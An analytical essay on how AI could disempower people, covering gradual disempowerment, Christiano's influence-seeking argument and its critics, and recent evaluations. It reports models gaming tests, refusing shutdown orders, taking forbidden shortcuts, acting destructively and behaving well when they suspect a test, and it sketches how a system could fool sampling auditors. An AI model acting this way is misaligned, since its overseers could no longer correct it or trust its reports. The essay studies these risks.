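Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. No transcripts showed such signs for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

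Sharma and colleagues examined users' ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Ratings were above average for all three forms of potential, but poor when people seemed to have acted on the advice. Ratings stayed above average when people appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, presumably because those people did not know that anything was wrong.

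This gives Oberman's assumption some support, but the study compares different conversations and does not follow the same people as their reliance grows. Developers also rarely train on raw ratings alone. The researchers tested a preference model, which is a program that scores an AI system's answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training of that kind may not encourage an adviser to build reliance, but it does not reliably discourage it.

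The severity ratings also call for some caution. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" would meet that standard even if a person had rated the conversation severe. The data also cover only one company's chatbot, one conversation at a time.

Two of the study's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they distinguish the two ideas. Situational disempowerment concerns how well a person sees, judges and acts within their circumstances. Society-wide disempowerment concerns the circumstances themselves. As AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, people have fewer ways to affect what those systems do. In *Position* (2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe the possible result as an "effectively irreversible"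 loss of influence. A factory planner who loses a job to AI may understand exactly what has happened and respond in line with their own values, yet have no say in how the factory runs. A billionaire whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory still has influence but misjudges the situation.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working without it before AI systems work alone. If those partnerships distort their members' judgement, more and more important work could stop reflecting human values. The conversations in the study do not test this hypothesis. They show that chatbots influence some people in harmful ways, but nearly all of those people could have ended the conversation, so the study is weak evidence that the influence is hard to take back.

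### A test for control

People who hand a decision over to an AI don't necessarily lose control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In a particular case, these safeguards are real only if people can notice a problem, agree that it is one, and withdraw the system without suffering losses they can't bear.

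Gradual problems can be hard to notice. A recruiter who reads only ten of 200 applications will not learn that the best candidate was among the other 190, and chatbot users who have adopted a false belief tend to rate the conversation highly. Davidson argues that gradual problems give people time to understand them and respond, with help from AI. This seems right for failures that cause accidents or lost sales, but it is less convincing when the problem damages people's judgement, especially if they ask the same system whether anything is wrong.

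Agreement is easiest inside a single organisation, where a manager can decide. Across a society, some people will profit from a system that harms others, and they may sincerely deny that there is a problem. For example, Charles I easily saw that Parliament was taking his powers, but Parliament did not consider this a problem.

How much a firm loses by giving up an AI system depends on what others do. The firm with 20,000 applications could hire its recruiters back, but it would be paying for work that its rivals get almost free as long as they keep their software. An agreement to stop together would reduce that disadvantage, though each firm would still need people who could do the job. A firm that does not know how withdrawal would affect it can switch the system off in one department for a week and see how the work goes.

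## Whether institutions would still serve people who are no longer needed

An institution can keep full control of its AI systems and still stop serving people it no longer needs. This is the first version of premise 3. Kulveit and colleagues made the main case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and most of the later debate responds to that paper. The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which researchers urged people to start preparing for it.

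### Six claims

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures respond to what people do, and on the whole they give people much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep them this way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If they come to depend less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
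4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. For example, a mining company that runs a hospital in a remote town has its own reason to keep the hospital open, because sick miners can't dig. Residents can also petition the company and back up the petition with a strike. If machines take over the mine, the company loses that reason, and residents can still petition but can no longer strike. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much they owe to being useful, because every society so far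 has needed its people.

The paper calls an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. This is different from the alignment of an AI system, because the mine's AI could do exactly what the managers ask while the company abandons the town.

### The economy

People earn money by working, and firms compete to sell them things they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in almost all mental work, including the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move into.

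Suppose an economy produces an income of 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital (land, buildings, machines and computers, and the companies that hold them) receive 40. Output then grows tenfold, to 1,000, while workers' share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers still receive 60, but the owners of capital now receive 940. Because workers have a much smaller share of all spending power, firms have much less reason to consider them when deciding what to make next.

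In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay as rich as before, or get richer, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose total income grows tenfold while workers' wages and the amount of land stay the same. If buyers spend the same fraction of their income on land as before, its price rises tenfold, and workers can afford a tenth as much. Food and housing would become more expensive too, although AI-made entertainment might cost almost nothing.

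Firms can sell to each other, so their need for customers might not lead them to keep people's incomes up. The paper cites a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to trade with other automated companies because it is faster. They eventually form a "production web" that does not need people as workers or customers. For example, an automated power plant could sell electricity to a data centre, which runs software for the factory that makes the plant's turbines.

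Wages might give little warning. The paper charts a simplified model in which wages rise while there are still tasks that only people can do, then collapse before automation is complete. So a decade of rising pay would not refute the argument.

Economists disagree about how far labour's share of income would fall. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expects it to reach zero. Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the assumptions that result needs, including assumptions about how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. The question is empirical, and the evidence so far is limited. Labour's share survived electricity and computers, but those technologies left people plenty of work that machines could not do.

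### Culture

The paper defines culture broadly, to include beliefs, customs, values, art and media. Many ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes does. Harmful ideas spread too, but a community that adopts a very destructive one tends to lose out to others, and the idea disappears with it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit, because AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves. An ideology that led its human followers to die out could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

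They give Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early, mild example of an idea that machines help to spread. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, could then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. But human fascination did much of the spreading, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent the behaviour. The case also shows people noticing a cultural trend they disliked and limiting it.

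Relative disempowerment in culture might be quite pleasant. The paper compares it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, and AI systems might use them as a resource in cultural conflicts too complex for people to follow.

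### The state

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to invest in its citizens.

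The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Its government can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and can be less responsive to everyone else. However, Norway was already a democracy when it became a major oil exporter and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a large income that does not depend on citizens. But Norway also continued to tax its people and need their work, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed neither.

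Soldiers and police officers also protect people because they can refuse orders. A government that mistreats the population they come from risks a mutiny or a coup. Automated forces would remove that risk, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it begins. In the relative version, crime is low and public services are good, but elected politicians approve AI-drafted laws that few people can understand. In the absolute version, the government treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

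*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government could move in this direction without anyone intending it. AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems. The government moves its analysts to the crises and loses the people who could plan ahead. The remaining staff look slow compared with AI, so the government hands over more decisions. Once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than the government is willing to pay, even though elections continue.

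In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach this point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they adopt safeguards such as a way to contest AI decisions. These durations come from the model's assumptions rather than data about governments, so they are not a forecast. Regardless of the timing, a right to contest decisions achieves little if nobody has enough expertise to use it.

### Why the three might fail together

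Institutions can correct each other, as when governments regulate companies and voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues respond that the same connections can also spread harm from one institution to another. For decades, tobacco companies spent money to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people with AI could similarly pay for campaigns to relax the rules on doing so, then use the extra profit to pay for more campaigns.

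Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. In the example above, workers receive 60 out of 1,000. If the government taxes away half of the owners' 940 and gives it to workers, they have 530, or 53% of all income, not far below their original share. But 470 of that, nearly nine-tenths, now comes through the government. Workers who once funded the state now depend on it, and a hostile government could take away most of their income. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content by deciding what may circulate gains power over what voters believe.

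The three systems could also influence each other for the better. In the exchange that followed *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors argued that the economy and culture could easily go wrong together, and worried most that the ideas that favour handing power to AI as quickly as possible would win. Davidson answered that the paper had not made clear why the three systems, which serve people reasonably well now, would not keep each other healthy. He agreed that culture would probably shift towards handover even if people kept their money, but still thought it unlikely that all people would end up disempowered. They disagree about how strong these forces are, which nobody has measured.

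### Capital ownership as a safeguard

People can live on what they own as well as on wages. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can copy them so cheaply that competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. People could also have AI advisers invest for them, and governments could tax AI income.

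If workers in the example also owned a tenth of all capital, their income would rise from 64 to 154, but their share of total income would fall from 64% to about 15%. They would be better off in most ways, though they could afford less land if its price rose tenfold. Owning this much capital would protect their standard of living much better than their influence.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, accepts that humanity could live off its investments, but doesn't expect this by default in a competitive AI economy. One of Millidge's examples is the English landed aristocracy, which owned the most valuable assets when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to the entrepreneurs who built the new economy.

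Index funds, which buy a small piece of every large listed company, would not fully solve this problem, because new fortunes may come from unlisted companies. Another of the paper's authors replied to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Others answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest without moving it to AI.

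There are other reasons to expect ownership to become concentrated. Trammell draws on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that the rich save more of their income and get higher returns, partly because large funds can hire better managers. Between 1980 and 2010, American universities with larger endowments tended to get higher returns. Concentrated ownership has a limited effect on incomes while most income comes from work, but in an economy where 94% of income goes to capital, it would almost entirely determine how income is distributed.

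Property also depends on the state, because a share certificate is worth little if no court will enforce it. Kulveit made this point in the exchange, and Davidson objected that property already depends on the state today. The answer was that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. If AI took over most work, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position. Many pensioners live securely for decades without working, but they have the votes and support of younger people whom the economy still needs.

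Davidson suggested that a government could give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then not need new payments every year, but they would still need the state to protect their accounts. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) raises the concern that even if everyone were comfortable, society could become static, with a permanent ruling class that had less reason to care about anyone else.

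### Misaligned AI, or a few people in charge?

Davidson's main criticism is that the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, rather than with everyone disempowered. Davidson expects leaders with truthful AI advisers to reach an agreement before they all lose control, partly because they would deal with each other repeatedly.

Part of this dispute is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He accepts that the problem would go away if "aligned" meant something as ambitious as pursuing what humanity would want after long reflection. But even under Kulveit's definition, Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so they also disagree about what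 would happen.

Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the state more than its leaders, in line with his comparison with the British monarchy. The systems could serve the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asks why systems that served the state would not pursue its official aims, such as protecting its people. They might, but a state also aims at economic growth and military strength, and somebody has to decide which aim comes first when they conflict.

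Leaders might also give up control knowingly. One of the paper's authors imagined someone accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI act freely afterwards. Others might have to accept similar deals to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate could still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. And if the safest AI systems performed worse than the rest, competition could spread misaligned systems even after researchers had learned to build aligned ones.

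Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that do not seek power but divert almost all of what they produce to worthless projects. Users still do better than non-users. They adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement, and they prefer systems that flatter them to systems that warn them. Davidson found the story more convincing than expected, but changes this large still seemed unlikely to him. He doubted, among other things, that mild misalignment would last, because companies could assign millions of AI systems, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, to correct it. If those systems secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would come from AI that seeks influence, which is the second version of premise 3.

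People's economic usefulness may limit the damage in that case too. Participants in the exchange noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and suggested that this was because the governments needed them. If so, a misaligned AI would be more dangerous in a society that no longer depended on human work.

Estimates of the overall risk are personal judgements and vary widely. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity going extinct by gradually ceding control to AI, on top of other risks from AI. Davidson considers it far less likely that everyone would lose power without misaligned AI. Even if Davidson is right, billions of people could lose their influence to a small elite. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasted and what the elite did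 with its power.

### Whether handover to good AI would be a loss

The paper tends to treat handing decisions to AI as a bad thing. Davidson objects that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so well-aligned AI might make much better decisions on their behalf. Insisting on human judgement could be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. This is a good reason to hand over many decisions but a weaker reason to give up control. A patient may let a surgeon decide how to operate and still want to be able to change surgeons. Some people also value governing themselves for its own sake, so evidence that AI makes better decisions would not change their minds.

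It may also be hard to tell whether an AI is giving people what they want if it helped to shape what they want. Davidson expects people to keep their cultural influence as long as they have most of the money, because AI systems would have to produce things that people choose to consume. Davidson also expects that people who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that economists usually take preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. Kulveit also said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence the views of Elon Musk, who has more than ten million times their wealth.

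Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, but another author pointed out that the owners might be shareholders in companies competing for clicks. The evidence from chatbots only partly supports Davidson's view, since users who had adopted a false belief still tended to rate the conversation well. Studies following people for several years could show whether their friends noticed the harm and avoided it themselves.

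### Resistance and repair

In the paper, society slides towards disempowerment with little opposition. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this is implausible because the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest and political movements. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Workers in creative industries have already used strikes and collective bargaining to demand protection from AI. Many of the workers whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

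Jedlička expects the European Union, with its strong protections for workers, and China, with its tight political control, to follow different paths from the United States. People may also react before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. Such a break could slow or even stop AI development.

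This is a serious gap in the paper, although Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance and expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make it less effective. The historical examples are only partly reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance therefore has its best chance before handover has gone far. Jedlička also accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. If the critique is right, a smooth, worldwide decline is less likely and violent conflict more likely.

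Davidson is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that gradual problems leave people time to respond, so most of the work on them can wait until people understand them better. He also argues that if everyone were heading for absolute disempowerment, they would all have a strong reason to stop it. One of the authors replied that political leaders already regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers, so having good AI advisers available might not be enough. A later comment suggested that advisers would probably warn people that they were about to die, but might not warn them about a future merely much worse than it could have been.

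Waiting would also make the problem harder to fix. People repair institutions by voting, striking, withholding taxes and refusing orders, and most of these methods would become weaker as the problem grew. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels as a case where some of the harm became clear only after societies had come to depend on them. Whether people would act in time is an empirical question, but they may be unable to try again if they act too late.

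### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

AI systems could gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and influence without force, while people stay comfortable. A commenter on the version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* posted on the forum LessWrong argues that this would be much less troubling to someone who isn't especially loyal to the human species. On this view, AI agents might deserve control over the future just as human children do. Aristocrats lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but most other people gained, and individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse. People might likewise live on legally protected property, as retirees do today, and trade with AI systems to the benefit of both.

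Whether institutions would still serve people who are no longer needed is partly a factual question. People would need something to trade, and the law would have to bind AI systems far more capable than the people it protected. By comparison, chimpanzees could not have saved their forests by passing laws against humans. If AI systems earned higher returns on their capital than people did on theirs, they could eventually own nearly everything, and relative disempowerment could become absolute. Hardly anyone would find that outcome acceptable if it left people unable to afford food.

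The remaining disagreement is about values. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if people live comfortably. Someone who gives equal weight to the interests of AI systems might see it as a transfer of the world's resources to new owners. That view assumes AI systems have interests, which nobody has established. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's description of a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, a "Disneyland with no children". Even someone with no special loyalty to humanity would have little reason to want such a civilisation.

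## AI systems that seek influence

In the second version of premise 3, the harm comes from AI systems that seek influence rather than from institutions that have stopped needing people. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described two ways training could produce systems that do not serve people. Some systems would pursue what developers can measure instead of what people want. Others would perform well because good performance gets them influence.

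### Goals that are easy to measure

Trial and error works well when someone can quickly tell which attempts succeeded. One of Christiano's examples is persuading a voter, Bob, to support a candidate, Alice. A campaign can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that win votes, but it has no similar way to measure whether it has helped Bob find out if Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

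Suppose a city uses an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system may send patrols to streets with many burglaries, which reduces both actual and reported crime. When the easy improvements run out, it may lower the figure further by lengthening the form for reporting a burglary. Christiano imagines this ending with law enforcement that hides its failures and suppresses complaints. Such a system would largely determine what the public knows about crime, even if it did not want influence.

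People can respond by choosing a better measure, for instance by surveying residents about burglaries. Christiano expects fixes like this to work for a while. Once the systems become too complicated for people to understand, people will need AI to design the fixes too, and they will judge that AI by results they can measure. He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

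AI models already pursue scores in ways their users would not want. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models that managed a Linux computer and could see the results of automatic tests as they worked. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 tried to satisfy the tests without doing the work properly in 8% to 9% of tasks. xAI's Grok 4 Fast hardly ever did, mainly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 completed up to 75%. A customer who compared only completion rates would therefore choose GPT-5.2, even though it tried to game the tests more often.

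The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more extreme case. A configuration mistake had made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve, and a model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. People noticed what had happened in both cases, as they usually do when a school teaches to the test or a hospital manipulates its waiting list. The mechanism leads to catastrophe only if AI systems become better at raising the score than people are at noticing how they did it.

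### How training could favour influence-seeking

Christiano's second mechanism begins once training produces systems that understand the world well and can adapt their behaviour to achieve a goal.

Two AI systems might keep a company's accounts equally well but have different aims. One aims to keep the accounts accurate. The other aims to gain influence, and keeps them accurate because it understands that its developers will discard a system that makes mistakes. Both get the same score, so training that depends only on the score does not favor the first. If training happens to produce the second system, it will keep that system.

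Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce the second kind. He is concerned because influence would be useful for a wide variety of goals, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

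Christiano compares AI systems that seek influence to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Things that try to expand tend to become more common unless something holds them back, whether or not they are persuasive. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a *Vox* article had misunderstood "influence" as skill at persuading people. Because the argument is about expansion, Christiano thinks it applies to a whole economy as well as to a single model. Engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it grows are also selecting for whatever makes it grow.

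Rewarding good behaviour can give an influence-seeking system a reason to seem honest. Suppose the company gives more work to accounting systems that seem honest, and its auditors examine one account in ten. If an influence-seeking system could tell which account they would examine, it would only need to keep that one in order. Stricter standards would help if the system could not predict or control what the auditors saw, but otherwise they would mostly teach it what to show them.

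Christiano concludes that people can suppress influence-seeking only while they have some advantage in knowledge over the systems they are checking. When AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the checking will have to be automated. If developers train the checker in the same way, it might also seek influence and let other systems through.

This last step is less secure than the earlier ones. Checking a system's work is easier than doing it, so a weaker and better understood model might be good enough as a checker. Two influence-seeking systems with different goals would not necessarily cooperate, since one could gain by reporting the other. Developers would still need a way to tell whether the two had found a reason to cooperate.

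### Whether good aims could form first

Christiano himself finds some reassurance in the fact that training changes systems gradually. An early accounting system would be too simple to work out that producing accurate accounts would gain it influence, so a tendency to seek influence would not improve its score. By the time it could work this out, it might already be aiming at roughly the right thing, and training would build on that aim rather than start again.

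Christiano answers that training could still favor influence-seeking in a system whose goal is only roughly right. Suppose the system cares about accuracy but misunderstands how to record a lease. Training could improve its score by teaching it the rule, or by making it slightly more inclined to do whatever gets it more work. As long as the system's idea of its goal is imperfect, he argues, a small increase in influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a small correction to that idea.

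Neither side has shown which kind of change would be more common. But the reassurance implies that if training often pushed systems towards influence-seeking, the first ones to have the tendency should be bad at hiding it, and researchers should be able to catch some of them.

### From useful to sought

Philosophers have mostly criticised the claim that influence-seeking would be common because so many goals favour it. Turner and colleagues formalised this claim using a measure of power that averages over many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the claim conflates three different ones. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that many would pursue it far enough to disempower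 humanity permanently.

Most people would not rob a bank, even if the money would be useful and they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI system could similarly be misaligned without being dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it was willing to disempower them for it.

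Thorstad also questions what the mathematics can show about trained systems. Suppose an agent values being switched off at 3 and two other outcomes at 2 and 1. The three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the agent would rather stay on. Turner and colleagues' results depend on counting rearrangements like these. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The two numbers can be swapped, but that does not show that the person could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad rearrangements but does not make any of them likely.

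The count also depends on how one describes the options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Most rearrangements would then favour entering that network. If an agent really would enter it, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it would not, because a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the original count is not a good guide to behaviour either.

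In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, who use judgement about what to reward. The theorems also tend to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand why they should not. Language models understand a good deal of ordinary morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and explained why. This answer shows that such a model understands what people mean by a request better than the simple game-playing programs in many examples of misalignment do. The answer is weak evidence about the model's aims, because an influence-seeking system would give the same one.

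*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of possible futures. If one option leaves open every future that another does, and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose the first. This argument applies to staying alive and, with some simplification, to gathering information.

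In real choices, it is rarely clear which option gives an agent more power. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome, with the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes will take the first option, because it can then be sure to avoid the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, because 25% is better than one in nine. Neither option gives more power in general, so predicting the choice requires some knowledge of what the agent wants.

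Tarsney makes an exception for power that is nearly absolute. An agent with that much power could achieve almost any goal, so most agents of the kind Tarsney considers would be tempted to seek it, unless trying had very serious downsides or they already expected to get most of what they wanted. The prediction that agents will seek power is much weaker in a world like the present one, where even the strongest cannot hope for that much and trying is dangerous. This is a bigger problem for Christiano's scenario, which begins with many AI systems working in an ordinary economy, than for one in which a single system is far ahead of everyone else.

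### Replies to the critics

Christiano's argument depends only partly on counting goals. Developers do use judgement, as Thorstad says, but they can judge only the behaviour they see. Training would quickly correct a system that robbed old ladies in front of its developers, but not one that would do so only when nobody could stop it, because that difference would never affect its score. Thorstad could answer that nothing makes such a system likely. His critique therefore leaves influence-seeking possible but removes one of the main reasons for expecting it by default.

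Another approach is to start with a particular reward instead of a range of possible goals. In Oberman's model, an AI adviser rewarded for users' approval does best by making them rely on it, if the relationship lasts long enough. Oberman chose this approach partly to avoid the assumptions about goals that Thorstad and Tarsney criticise. The model supports only a modest conclusion, since encouraging users to come back is far less extreme than trying to disempower humanity.

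How much certainty the argument needs depends on the stakes. Tarsney says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, but doubts that the tendency will be hard to train out. Bales takes the risk seriously but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it.

### What tests of AI models have found

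*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes preferring power for its own sake from pursuing power to complete a task. It tests for the preference with multiple-choice questions that involve no obvious task. The two largest sets of results below concern models that had a task.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and colleagues counted a model as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what its task required. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. After this correction, rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini often started the next task on its list before anyone asked it to, which the researchers regard as more confusion than strategy. The rate did not rise when they warned models that they would be terminated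 for failing too many tests. Under that threat, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair earlier failures and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination.

These rates exclude refusals to stop, the result that matters most for control. Azarm and colleagues counted them separately, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Partway through the work, the researchers sent some models an order to stop, with the correct security code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these orders and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, generally on the grounds that the order might not be genuine. A careful employee might also question an unexpected order, so the refusals are not clear evidence of influence-seeking, but they would make the models just as hard to stop in a real emergency.

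Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office and computing tasks that they could complete by an official route or by a shortcut, such as moving another team's budget without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had none in 168 attempts, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. The total includes some task versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut.

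In this experiment, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts when the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut. When the researchers blocked the official route, the number rose to 37. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of attempts if it helped with the task and in less than 1% if it did not. Models were therefore more likely to take the shortcut when it was useful, as the theory predicts. But they were usually trying to finish the job they had been given, and most had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

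Some earlier tests reported much more alarming behaviour. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a 2025 study found that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths tasks, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Other tests used fictional companies or put models under heavy pressure, so their rates are better evidence of what models can do in such situations than of how often they do it in ordinary work.

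The tests support Christiano's first mechanism more than his second. Models cut corners to complete tasks and pass tests, but researchers have found little sign of systems that pursue influence as a goal of their own. If gradual training produces clumsy influence-seekers before capable ones, this is some evidence that the tendency is uncommon so far. However, the tests were short. Each task in *SysAdmin* lasted at most 25 turns, so a system had little opportunity to benefit later from any influence it gained.

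Results from successive Claude models are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 engaged in risky behaviour on its own initiative less than Sonnet 4.6 did. In tests, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5's behaviour about the same as Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it recognised these actions as wrong while taking them.

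### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it gets the same result as one that always behaves well. Sonnet 5, which took fewer risks than its predecessor, also mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put such suspicions into words. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

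*Instrumental Choices* used tasks designed to resemble ordinary work, and only 11 of its 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned a test. Realistic tasks may have made models less suspicious, but the transcripts cannot reveal suspicions that a model never expressed. Suspicion alone is not evidence of influence-seeking, since a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing could recognise a test whatever its aims. Rates of bad behaviour have fallen while awareness of tests has risen, so researchers cannot easily tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

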